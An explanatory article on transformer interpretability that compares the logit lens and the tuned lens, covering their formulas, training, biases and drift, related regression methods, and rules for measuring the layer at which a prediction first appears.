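# The tuned lens and the logit lens: how a learned probe at each layer changes where a transformer's computations appear to begin

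## How the logit lens reads a middle layer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers and produces a prediction only at the top. The logit lens and the tuned lens both convert the numbers at a middle layer into a ranking of possible next words, as if that layer were the last. The logit lens does this with the model's own output step, unchanged. The tuned lens, introduced three years later, first applies a correction learned for each layer, and a recognisable prediction then often appears several layers earlier. Researchers use these rankings to identify the layer at which a model arrives at a prediction. If the two lenses give different layers, researchers have to determine whether the earlier result comes from the model's computation or from the correction.

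### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The output at each position is therefore a prediction of the next token. At the position of "Barack", for example, a good model puts much of the probability on "Obama".

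An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the stack has 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper compares it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

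The hidden state h_ℓ is the value of the residual stream at one token position after layer ℓ. Let L be the number of layers and F_k the vector that layer k adds. The last hidden state is then

h_L = h_ℓ + Σ F_k

where the sum runs over the later layers, k = ℓ+1 up to L.

Three steps turn h_L into a prediction. A final normalisation (LayerNorm in GPT-2) centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column of weights per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score called a logit. A token scores high when the vector points in the direction of that token's column. Finally, softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

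Two measures show how good a prediction from a middle layer is. The first is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a distribution Q with a reference distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log₂( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum over all vocabulary tokens v. It is zero when the two are equal, and with a base-2 logarithm its unit is the bit. Suppose that the model's final output splits its probability evenly between two tokens and a middle layer gives them 25% and 75%. The divergence is about 0.21 bits. With the roles of P and Q exchanged it is 0.19, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, a point that caused some trouble in the early work. The second measure is perplexity, which compares a prediction with the text itself: it is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ of the probability that the prediction gave to the token that really came next. A model that spread its probability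 evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257, and one that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1.

### Leaving out the later layers

Since the residual stream is a sum, one can write the model's final logits from the standpoint of any layer:

final logits = LayerNorm( h_ℓ + Σ F_k ) · W_U

Here Σ F_k again stands for everything that the layers after ℓ will add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

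LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm( h_ℓ ) · W_U

This derivation comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The inventor of the method, who writes under the name nostalgebraist, had reached the same operation by a more informal route. GPT-2 uses a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the bottom and to turn vectors into token scores at the top. That matrix works as a dictionary between the two spaces, and nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, simply tried the dictionary on the vectors in between. (The original plots normalised each vector but left out LayerNorm's learned rescaling, a small departure from the formula above.)

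To apply the logit lens, one runs the model once on a text, keeps the hidden state at every layer and position, and puts each through the normalisation, W_U and softmax. This requires no training. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display as a heatmap with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. Each cell shows the most probable token, and its colour represents that token's probability, rank or a similar quantity. Reading a column from bottom to top gives the prediction trajectory at that position. In an example from a Northeastern University course page, the successive readings for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet".

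Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, describe the logit lens as one of a family of lenses that multiply the hidden state by a matrix, add a vector, and then apply the model's frozen normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens uses the identity matrix and a zero vector, while the tuned lens uses a learned matrix and vector.

A logit lens reading is the output the model would have produced if every later layer had added nothing to the residual stream, which never happens in training or use. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may lose its place to later layers, as *PatchLens* points out, and information that later layers use may never appear among the top-ranked tokens. The method also assumes a "pre-LayerNorm" transformer, in which each layer normalises its own input and leaves the residual stream as a plain running sum. Belrose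 and colleagues designed their analysis for this type, which is by far the more common, and left the 350-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT out of their plots because it normalises after each layer rather than before it.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The main example in the 2020 post is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The lowest layers of GPT-2 sometimes gave nonsense. Higher layers gave guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, although some positions skipped one of these phases. Many wrong guesses were plausible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", which later layers changed to a comma, but the real text had "billion". After "aut", it first showed "oreceptor", which the upper layers changed to the correct "oregressive".

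The top guess is only one token in a distribution over 50,257, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final choice at each layer. By the middle layers, the model had usually narrowed the candidates a great deal, even where their order was still wrong. The KL divergence from the final output fell sharply across the first layer and smoothly after that. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the same kind of improvement across layers in a 12-layer model, measured over 204,800 tokens. The logit lens's top guess was the correct next token 3.0% of the time after the first layer, 8.6% after the sixth, 22.7% after the ninth and 39.0% after the last, where the lens gives the model's actual output.

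The post also reported that the readings almost never looked like the input token, even one layer up. From this, nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards its input at once and works in terms of predictions from then on, but soon had to soften the claim. Commenters objected that the plots measured only the divergence from the output. When divergence was measured from the input, there was still a jump after the first step, but it was far smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000, and some words kept their rank much better than others.

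One of those words was "plasma". The prompt had one sentence about people who use the word for a state of matter, then a second that opened in nearly the same way and stopped just before the word was due again. GPT-2 correctly supplied "plasma". Under the logit lens, the word ranked poorly at the final position until the very last layers, but it remained visible far up the stack at the position where it first appeared in the prompt. So even when a word shows up late at one position, the information may have been in the model all along, at a different position or in a form that W_U does not pick up. In a highly repetitive text, the pattern likewise became visible under the lens only in the upper half of the network. According to the post, a lens of this sort shows part of what the activations contain, and other information in them may not be expressible as scores over tokens.

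A commenter later found a paper on BERT, an older transformer from Google, that used essentially the same technique and had appeared a few months before the post.

### Why a middle layer is readable at all

Predicting text does not require that W_U turn a vector from layer 20 into a meaningful prediction. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors by some arbitrary angle at each layer. All the information would survive, but the logit lens would return noise. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real transformers tend not to do this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so it is easiest to leave existing content as it is, in the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Since the penalty grows with the square of a weight, many small changes incur a smaller penalty than one large change, which favors spreading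 the work over many layers.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The logit lens would still work too, because W_U would rotate with the rest. Its success depends on the middle layers using the same coordinates as the last layer, whatever those coordinates are.

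Belrose and colleagues also give a more formal argument, taken from earlier work on image classifiers, that layers refine a prediction step by step. To first order around a middle hidden state, the model's final loss (its prediction error) is the loss at that state plus one term for each later layer, which is the inner product of the layer's output with the gradient of the loss. Training can lower the loss by making these inner products negative, which means that each layer pushes the hidden state in a direction that improves the prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The team also removed layers one at a time. Removing the first did serious damage, but removing any other barely raised perplexity.

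The alignment was weak in absolute terms, however. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, which is much more than random vectors would give in a space of over eight million dimensions, but means that less than 1% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest may have no immediate bearing on the next token. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that in models with long vectors, the embedding and unembedding matrices interact mostly with a small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves the other dimensions free for layers to store information for later layers, and the logit lens shows very little of that information.

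### GPT-Neo and the variant that keeps the last layer

GPT-2 turned out to be an easy case. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to the post about a new notebook, which tried the lens on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Among them was GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI built along the lines of GPT-3, and there the plain logit lens failed to extract anything useful. The notebook offered a variant that does not drop all the later layers. It keeps the last one and runs it directly on the middle hidden state:

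LogitLens_ext(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm( h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ) ) · W_U

If a model converts vectors into output coordinates in its final layer, applying that layer to a middle layer's vector before decoding may allow the conversion to happen. But this makes the reading less direct. The final layer is given a kind of vector it never receives in normal operation, and the heatmap shows its contribution under an earlier layer's number.

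Nostalgebraist reported that the variant helped dramatically with some models, but Belrose and colleagues judged it only a partial success. They applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, using part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer as the prompt, and saw no interpretable prediction before layer 21 of the model's 32 layers. The plain lens also had trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and with the 125-million-parameter OPT from the same year. An existing method for reading a model's classification answers from its middle layers could not run on BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the logit lens's perplexity was too high on those models.

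These models, along with GPT-2 and Pythia, date from 2019 to 2023, and the measured failures are findings about that generation. The general concern remains, however. In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues still gave the poor match between the direct reading and the final prediction as the reason for training a lens.

### Readings that are not predictions

The logit lens can also give high probability to tokens that have little to do with what comes next. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens gave the input token very high probability at many layers and positions. The 2020 post had described the reverse in GPT-2, where the input token seemed to disappear after one layer. The difference may arise partly because some models change the vector very little in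 early layers. GPT-2's starting embedding, decoded directly, gives nearly all the probability to the input token, and any model with a similar arrangement would keep showing that token as long as the embedding dominated the residual stream. A top-ranked word in a low layer of BLOOM may therefore only repeat the input. An experimenter looking for the first layer at which a word appears will date it too early if that word is also the current input.

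GPT-style models have a different problem in their lowest layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped the logit lens's top guesses by how common each token is in text. In the early layers, most guesses fell outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that thousand, far more than in any other group, so picking tokens more or less at random would give the same result. The study treats the lens's failure on early layers as well established and advises against trusting its top guesses there.

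The last problem is harder to see in a heatmap, because it affects readings that look perfectly sensible. Belrose and colleagues asked whether the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. Let p(v) be the probability that the model's final layer gives to token v, averaged over every position in a large sample of text, and let q_ℓ(v) be the same average for the lens at layer ℓ. They call the lens unbiased at that layer if q_ℓ(v) = p(v) for every token in the vocabulary. Exact equality never holds in practice, so they measured the departure from it:

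bias at layer ℓ = D(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) )

The bias differs from the KL divergence at a single position because it averages the predictions over positions before comparing them. A layer whose predictions didn't depend on the context could still have a bias of zero if it always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Averaging also lets errors at different positions cancel. Because KL divergence is convex, the bias is never larger than the mean KL divergence across individual positions.

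For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, again with the last layer kept in the reading, and it persisted until the very end of the network. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on average, one sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them, and 5 bits means one thirty-second. The average is geometric and weighted by how often the model predicts each token. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues found that the final outputs of Pythia 160M had a bias of 0.0068 bits relative to those of the much larger Pythia 12B, an average discrepancy of about half a per cent.

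"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that the logit lens's readings across layers don't behave like a rational agent's beliefs being updated on new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, since anyone who knew the direction could bet against the agent and win on average. The readings from GPT-Neo do move predictably, because tokens that the lens underestimates at a middle layer tend to gain probability by the final layer. This bias also distorts estimates of when a prediction forms if they are based on the layer at which a token first ranks highest. The lens scores some tokens too high in every text, and it can rank others low at layers where the model already has good evidence for them.

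## How the tuned lens is built and trained

Belrose and colleagues attributed the logit lens's poor readings to two causes. The logit lens omits what the later layers add to the hidden state on average, so the tuned lens adds a learned bias vector b_ℓ to approximate it. The logit lens also treats the hidden state at layer ℓ as if it were in the final layer's coordinates, so the tuned lens uses a learned matrix A_ℓ to convert it.

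### A constant in place of the later layers

The logit lens sets the later layers' outputs to zero, which is reasonable if those outputs average zero across texts. If they instead average some other vector m, then the final normalisation and W_U were trained only on states to which the later layers had already added m. A state without m is unfamiliar input, so the reading can be nonsense even if h_ℓ contains the right information. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network may come to depend on this average as a fixed offset to its predictions, spread over many layers.

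The first change to the logit lens therefore replaces zero with a learned constant:

Debiased(h_ℓ) = LogitLens( h_ℓ + b_ℓ )

Each layer has one vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every text and position. Training adjusts b_ℓ to give the best predictions, so it may differ from the true average m.

If we ignore normalisation, adding b_ℓ changes a token's score by u_v · b_ℓ, where u_v is the token's column in W_U. This amount depends on the token and the layer but not on the text. A fixed shift like this suits the logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the full tuned lens was much less biased on that model.

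The same problem arises in neural networks that forecast the weather. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) adapted the tuned lens to three of them in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They point out that a residual stream accumulates each block's update, so its values drift away from zero with depth. They describe the lens's bias as a change of origin and its matrix as a change of basis.

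### Drift in Pythia 12B

Adding a constant can't correct the mismatch if different layers store the same information in different directions. According to the documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's software library *Tuned Lens*, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. A constant can undo the shift, but not the rotation or stretching.

Belrose and colleagues looked for such representational drift in the covariance matrices of the hidden states. The covariance matrix C of a layer has one entry for each pair of dimensions, which measures how strongly the two vary together over a large sample of text. Two layers that lay out information in the same way should have similar matrices. To compare them, the team used the Frobenius cosine similarity:

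S(C, C′) = Σ C_ij C′_ij / ( √Σ C_ij² · √Σ C′_ij² )

This treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. The division removes differences in overall scale, which would otherwise matter a great deal. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites findings that the length of the residual stream's vectors grows exponentially with depth in several models.

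In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate comparisons of covariance between layers. Suppose two layers share one dimension with a variance of 100, and each also has a dimension with a variance of 1 that is inactive in the other. Their similarity is 10,000/10,001, or almost exactly 1, but without the shared dimension it is 0. Belrose and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the two outlier dimensions, and found that similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The final layer's covariance also often differed sharply from that of the layers before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, because W_U is fitted to the final layer's layout.

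The *Primer* cites work in which removing the outlier dimensions, also called "rogue dimensions", significantly reduced a model's performance, and other work that linked their size to how often a token occurs in the training data. These dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers, so a logit lens reading may be poor simply because an outlier is present or missing. LayerNorm can make this worse because it divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, and one very large value raises that deviation and shrinks all the other values.

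The second change to the logit lens is therefore a learned matrix, which gives the full formula:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) = LayerNorm( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) · W_U

The pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) is the translator for layer ℓ. Some restatements leave out the LayerNorm, including the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods.

If the matrices do correct for drift, a translator should also work on layers whose layout resembles that of its own. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying each of Pythia 12B's translators to every other layer and measuring the resulting rise in cross-entropy, which they called the transfer penalty. The penalties were quite low overall, especially between neighbouring layers. They were usually higher between layers with less similar covariances, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78 between penalty and covariance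 similarity. Distance alone may explain part of this correlation, since penalties rise and similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

The penalty was larger when a translator trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions (layer 5 and later) was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. One possible reason is that this translator has learned to cancel two very large values, which introduces an error when those values are absent.

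### A two-dimensional example

As an example, a toy model has hidden states of two numbers each, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation. The token vectors are (1, 0) for "worst", (0, 1) for "best" and (−1, −1) for "the". The text so far is "It was the best of times, it was the", and the model's final prediction will be "worst".

Suppose that one middle layer stores everything a quarter-turn away from the final layout and holds the state (0, 3). Another layer uses the final layout, but the layers after it always add (3, 3), and its state is (−2, −3). The scores are inner products with the token vectors:

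| State | "worst" | "best" | "the" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), read directly | 0 | 3 | −3 | best |
| (3, 0), after the matrix | 3 | 0 | −3 | worst |
| (−2, −3), read directly | −2 | −3 | 5 | the |
| (1, 0), after the bias | 1 | 0 | −1 | worst |

The matrix in the second row sends (x, y) to (y, −x). The same matrix corrects every state at the rotated layer. In a different text, for example, it changes the state (−3, 0), which reads as "the" without correction, to (0, 3), which reads as "best". In the fourth row, the correction adds (3, 3) to the state. A matrix can't do this in general, because it always sends (0, 0) to itself.

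The rotation matrix gives the same scores as leaving the state at (0, 3) and moving the token vectors instead, with "worst" at (0, 1), "best" at (−1, 0) and "the" at (1, −1). The bias then adds 3 to the scores of "worst" and "best" and subtracts 6 from the score of "the". A translator is therefore equivalent to a new set of token vectors for its layer, plus a fixed offset to each token's score. It can't place each vector freely, because the same matrix moves all of them.

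The example assumes that (0, 3) already meant "worst". But the numbers would be the same if (0, 3) had meant "best" and the later layers had changed the model's answer by performing the quarter-turn themselves. The translator would then be reproducing a step that the model had not yet taken. The formula fits both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### A change of coordinates or a change of content

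Beylich and colleagues repeated the covariance test on their weather models, with and without translators. Without them, similarity fell with distance between layers, as in Pythia. With them, the covariances of most layers aligned much better, although the improvement was much weaker in ArchesWeather than in GraphCast and Aurora. The team concluded that most of the drift is a change of basis and attributed the rest to the models' gradual construction of the forecast. However, the test is less independent than it looks, because the team had trained the translators to reproduce the final state. The translated states would therefore resemble that state wherever a linear map could predict it, even where later layers perform real computation that happens to be nearly linear.

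Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, got a less favourable result on language models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into many components with only a few active at a time, on the hidden states of all layers together. They expected a component to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves what layers write to it. For a single token, though, components were often active at only one layer. Drift could explain this, because a feature whose coordinates change between layers would activate different components. But the findings were qualitatively the same when they first passed the states through ready-made tuned lens translators, for three Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Either the features themselves change between layers, or the translators align only part of the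 state because they are trained only to match predictions.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the rotation in a 12-layer model that he trained from scratch, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. In the earlier part of the network, a single rotation per layer accounted for most of the movement of the model's concepts (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This figure is more convincing because he fitted the rotation to ordinary token states, not to the concepts. In the last stretch, where the answer appears, the best rotation captured only 0.38 of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. The vectors also grew by a factor of 1.74, whereas a rotation leaves length unchanged. When Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers as a check, the measure gave 1.00.

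In this model, a translator can undo much of the early drift by rotating the hidden state. But if it produces the answer before the last few layers have added it to the state, it has to predict part of what those layers will add. Oskin notes that no decoder of hidden states can distinguish correcting drift from predicting later additions, because the state is the same either way. His results come from small models of one design.

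He also compared models trained from different random seeds. After he aligned their outputs, their concepts lay in frames about 90° apart, as unrelated frames would be. A translator trained on one model therefore probably won't work on another trained independently, even if the two share an architecture and training data.

### The training target

Training adjusts each translator to bring its reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Let p be the model's final distribution at a position and q_ℓ the tuned lens's distribution there. The loss is

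loss for layer ℓ = average over positions of D(p ‖ q_ℓ)

In the toy example, the final state (3, 0) gives "worst" a probability of 95.0%, "best" 4.7% and "the" 0.2%. Reading (0, 3) directly swaps the first two probabilities, which gives a KL divergence of 3.9 bits. The correct matrix reduces the divergence to zero.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the lens's score for a token is proportional to the lens's probability for that token minus the model's. For "worst" the difference is 4.7% − 95.0%, so a training step raises the score. It lowers the score of "best" by the same amount and leaves "the" unchanged, since both distributions already give it the same probability. In a real model, the gradient passes back through W_U and the normalisation to A_ℓ and b_ℓ, and the same A_ℓ and b_ℓ have to fit millions of positions. If a layer holds little information about the output, the loss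 is lowest for a distribution close to the overall frequencies of tokens, which affects readings from the earliest layers.

Belrose and colleagues chose the model's output as the training target, rather than the actual next token, because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things that the model has not. A hidden state may contain clues that the later layers never use, and a probe could combine them into a better prediction than the model's own. Its accuracy would then be partly due to the probe. When the target is the model's output, the lens does best when it reproduces the model's distribution exactly, including its mistakes. Machine learning researchers call this distillation and the target probabilities soft labels.

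*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses both targets. The paper studies sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose correct next-token probabilities an experimenter can calculate. One set of lenses was trained to match the final-layer predictions of models such as Gemma 4 E4B, and a second set to match the true probabilities. The first set shows how close a layer is to the model's final prediction, and the second shows how much a linear probe can recover about the process. These results can differ whenever the model's prediction is wrong.

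*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which applies the tuned lens to flattery in language models, says that training the lens to match the model's final output keeps it from learning extraneous information. This is only partly true. The training target removes any reward for predicting the next token better than the model does, but a translator can still match the final output using any feature of h_ℓ that correlates with it, even one that the later layers don't use. Only experiments that alter the hidden state can test whether the later layers use a feature.

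### Why the unembedding stays fixed

Earlier probes for image classifiers learned a new output layer at every depth. The tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding matrix, W_U, mainly to reduce the number of weights it has to learn. A new unembedding needs one weight for each combination of token and dimension, while a translator's matrix needs one for each pair of dimensions. In the largest GPT-2, an unembedding has about 80 million weights and a translator's matrix has 2.6 million. Separate unembeddings for all 48 layers would have 3.9 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself. Keeping W_U saves even more weights in BLOOM, whose vocabulary has over 250,000 tokens.

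Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding required considerably more steps and a larger batch size than training the smaller probe, and often resulted in worse perplexity.

*L³* (2026), a paper on a new type of transformer layer, instead trains a separate normalisation and unembedding for every layer, starting from copies of the model's own. The loss is the KL divergence D(q_ℓ ‖ p), which reverses the order used by the tuned lens, D(p ‖ q_ℓ). Training makes 500 passes over about 4.2 million tokens in batches of 8,192, for a total of 256,000 steps and about 2.1 billion tokens, counting repeats. The standard tuned lens recipe uses 250 steps and 65.5 million tokens. The paper doesn't test the two against each other, so the extra training may be mostly a precaution.

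Fixing W_U also limits what the probe can do. Belrose and colleagues compare the tuned lens to model stitching, which uses a single affine map to join the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another. Earlier work showed that such a map can connect independently trained networks with little loss. The tuned lens uses an affine map to join a middle layer to the output step of the same network.

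### The training run

The lens should learn from text similar to the model's training data. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained the lens on part of the validation set from the model's own pretraining and kept another part for evaluation. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so they used the validation set of the Pile, a large open text collection. A member of Meta's OPT team helped them train on OPT's unpublished validation set. They joined the documents and cut the text into chunks of 2,048 tokens.

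Each translator starts with A_ℓ equal to the identity matrix and b_ℓ equal to zero, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. It runs for 250 steps of 2^18 (262,144) tokens each. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, and the gradient's norm is capped at 1. When a reading keeps the model's last layer, as in the extended logit lens, the learning rate starts at 0.25 instead.

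A weight decay of 0.001 penalises large weights. Applied to A_ℓ itself, this would pull the matrix towards zero and gradually erase the hidden state. Lawson and colleagues describe how the library's code avoids the problem. It computes

translated state = h_ℓ + ( W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ )

and applies the penalty to W_ℓ. The effective matrix A_ℓ is the identity plus W_ℓ, so the penalty pulls the translator back towards the logit lens.

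These precautions don't always keep a translator from making readings worse. *LatentLens* (2026) followed the recipe closely, though with a learning rate of 0.1, to read image inputs inside language models, training on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. With the language model OLMo and the image encoder CLIP, the translators made early layers easier to interpret, but interpretability fell by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31. This happened even though the translators had started from the identity and used the usual weight decay. A translator can lower its KL divergence and still give top tokens that people find less meaningful, because the loss doesn't measure how meaningful the tokens are.

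For most purposes, training takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of translators in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* used the same hardware in 2026. Lev McKinney, one of the tuned lens's inventors, logged a run of 3 hours and 39 minutes on a single A10 GPU for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters (Levmckinney, *pythia-160m-deduped*, 2023). The Tuned Lens library's guide, *Training and evaluating lenses*, includes options for splitting a large model over several GPUs. Its standard commands train on the Pile's validation set and evaluate on 16.4 million tokens of the Pile's test set.

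A fine-tuned model may not need new translators. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations with an assistant, there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning apparently changed little in the coordinates that the translators depend on.

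### Fitting the later hidden states instead

A group in Jerusalem developed a similar method at the same time. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, also apply a learned matrix to a middle layer and then the model's own output step. Their matrix, however, learns to predict a later hidden state, and the model's token probabilities play no part in the fitting. For a source layer ℓ and any later layer ℓ′, they choose the matrix A that minimises

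Σ ‖ A h_ℓ − h_ℓ′ ‖²

over a sample of texts. This is ordinary linear regression without a bias term. The team ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model and took the hidden states at one random position in each sentence, against the 65.5 million positions in a tuned lens run.

The matrices predicted later states much better than the logit lens's assumption that a state passes upwards unchanged. In BERT, that assumption failed completely between most pairs of layers. The matrices also improved token predictions. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token read with a matrix matched the model's final choice in 28% to 45% of cases. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with a matrix than without one. In BERT, the rate with a matrix exceeded 25% from layer 3 onwards. The researchers also judged by hand whether BERT's five highest-ranked tokens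 at each layer fitted the sentence grammatically, and 85.4% did with a matrix, against 52.8% without one.

The team checked whether the matrices depended on the choice of text by fitting some on news articles and testing them on Wikipedia, and vice versa. The match rate hardly changed for BERT. For a 24-layer GPT-2, it fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other. These modest drops suggest that its matrices depend somewhat on the training text.

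The two objectives can lead to different matrices. Squared error penalises mistakes equally in every direction of the hidden state, even directions that barely affect the output, whereas KL divergence penalises mistakes only to the extent that they change the token probabilities. If a middle state is compatible with several final states, regression fits their average, which may not decode to the average prediction because normalisation and softmax are not linear. The tuned lens fits the prediction directly. The advantage of regression is that its target is a state the model really reaches, and that target can be at any layer. Yom Din and colleagues could therefore skip a few layers and let the model run normally from there, and some of these mixed schemes matched the final output better than a single jump to the end.

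*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks the map by replacing its single matrix with two narrow ones, which compress the hidden state to 1% of its dimensions and then expand it again. For the largest GPT-2, the compressed state has 16 dimensions, and the map has about 51,000 weights instead of 2.6 million. Beylich and colleagues combine features of both methods in their weather translators, which have a bias and start from the identity, like the tuned lens, but minimise squared error against a later state.

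Yom Din and colleagues point out that regression takes much less computing power than gradient descent on KL divergence. As of 2023, neither they nor Belrose and colleagues had compared the accuracy of the two methods, and both papers left the comparison to later work.

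## How the onset layer is measured and how far it moves

Each lens ranks every token in the vocabulary at every layer. To get an onset layer from these ranks, a researcher has to choose a token to follow and a rule for when that token counts as visible. Changing the rule can move the onset by several layers even with the same lens, so the onsets of two lenses are comparable only if both are measured with the same rule.

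### Rules for dating a prediction

Let r_ℓ be the rank of the chosen token at layer ℓ, where 1 is the top rank. The simplest rule takes the first layer at which the token's rank passes a threshold k:

first crossing(k) = the smallest ℓ with r_ℓ ≤ k

The token may fall back again later. A stricter rule takes the layer from which the token stays within the threshold all the way to the top of the network:

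last crossing(k) = the smallest ℓ with r_m ≤ k for every layer m from ℓ upwards

Prediction depth, a measure introduced in research on image classifiers, is the last crossing for k = 1 when the chosen token is the model's final prediction.

Suppose that a lens ranks a token 900th, 40th, 8th, 1st, 3rd and 1st over the six layers of a small model:

| Rule | Onset layer |
|---|---|
| Top ten (first crossing, k = 10) | 3 |
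| First place (first crossing, k = 1) | 4 |
| Stays first (last crossing, k = 1) | 6 |

The last two results differ only because the token slips to third place at layer 5. A slip like this may mean that the layer really changed the prediction, or just that several candidates had nearly equal scores.

The rule also affects how far a trained lens can move the onset. Suppose the ranks above come from the logit lens, and a tuned lens ranks the same token 60th, 5th, 1st, 1st, 2nd and 1st. The onset moves from layer 3 to layer 2 under the top-ten rule and from layer 4 to layer 3 under the first-place rule, but it stays at layer 6 under the stays-first rule. Both lenses must agree at the last layer, where they give the model's actual output. If the leading candidates still swap ranks near the last layer, prediction depth will be late under either lens.

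Prediction depth also works only for the token that the model finally outputs. An intermediate concept is never the top-ranked token at the final layer, so researchers usually have to measure its onset as the first layer where it crosses a threshold. Searching many layers and positions this way makes false positives more likely, because a word has more chances to cross the threshold by accident.

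Other rules compare whole distributions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a layer's distribution q and the final distribution p:

JSD(p, q) = H( (p + q)/2 ) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v), which is high when a distribution spreads its probability over many tokens. In bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. The "settling depth" is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less.

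This rule can disagree with the ranks in either direction. Suppose the final output gives one token 95%. A middle layer might give the same token 10% and spread the rest so thinly that no other token gets as much. The token already ranks first, but the divergence is about 0.62 bits (if the remaining tokens keep the same proportions among themselves), so the layer doesn't count as settled. Now suppose the final output splits 51% to 49% between two tokens and the middle layer reverses the split. The wrong token ranks first, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 bits.

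Chen and colleagues place settling at the first layer where the lowest divergence so far reaches 0.5, which is always the layer where the divergence itself first reaches 0.5. A distribution that later moves away from the final output therefore still counts as settled from that earlier layer, although they describe their notion of settling as strict.

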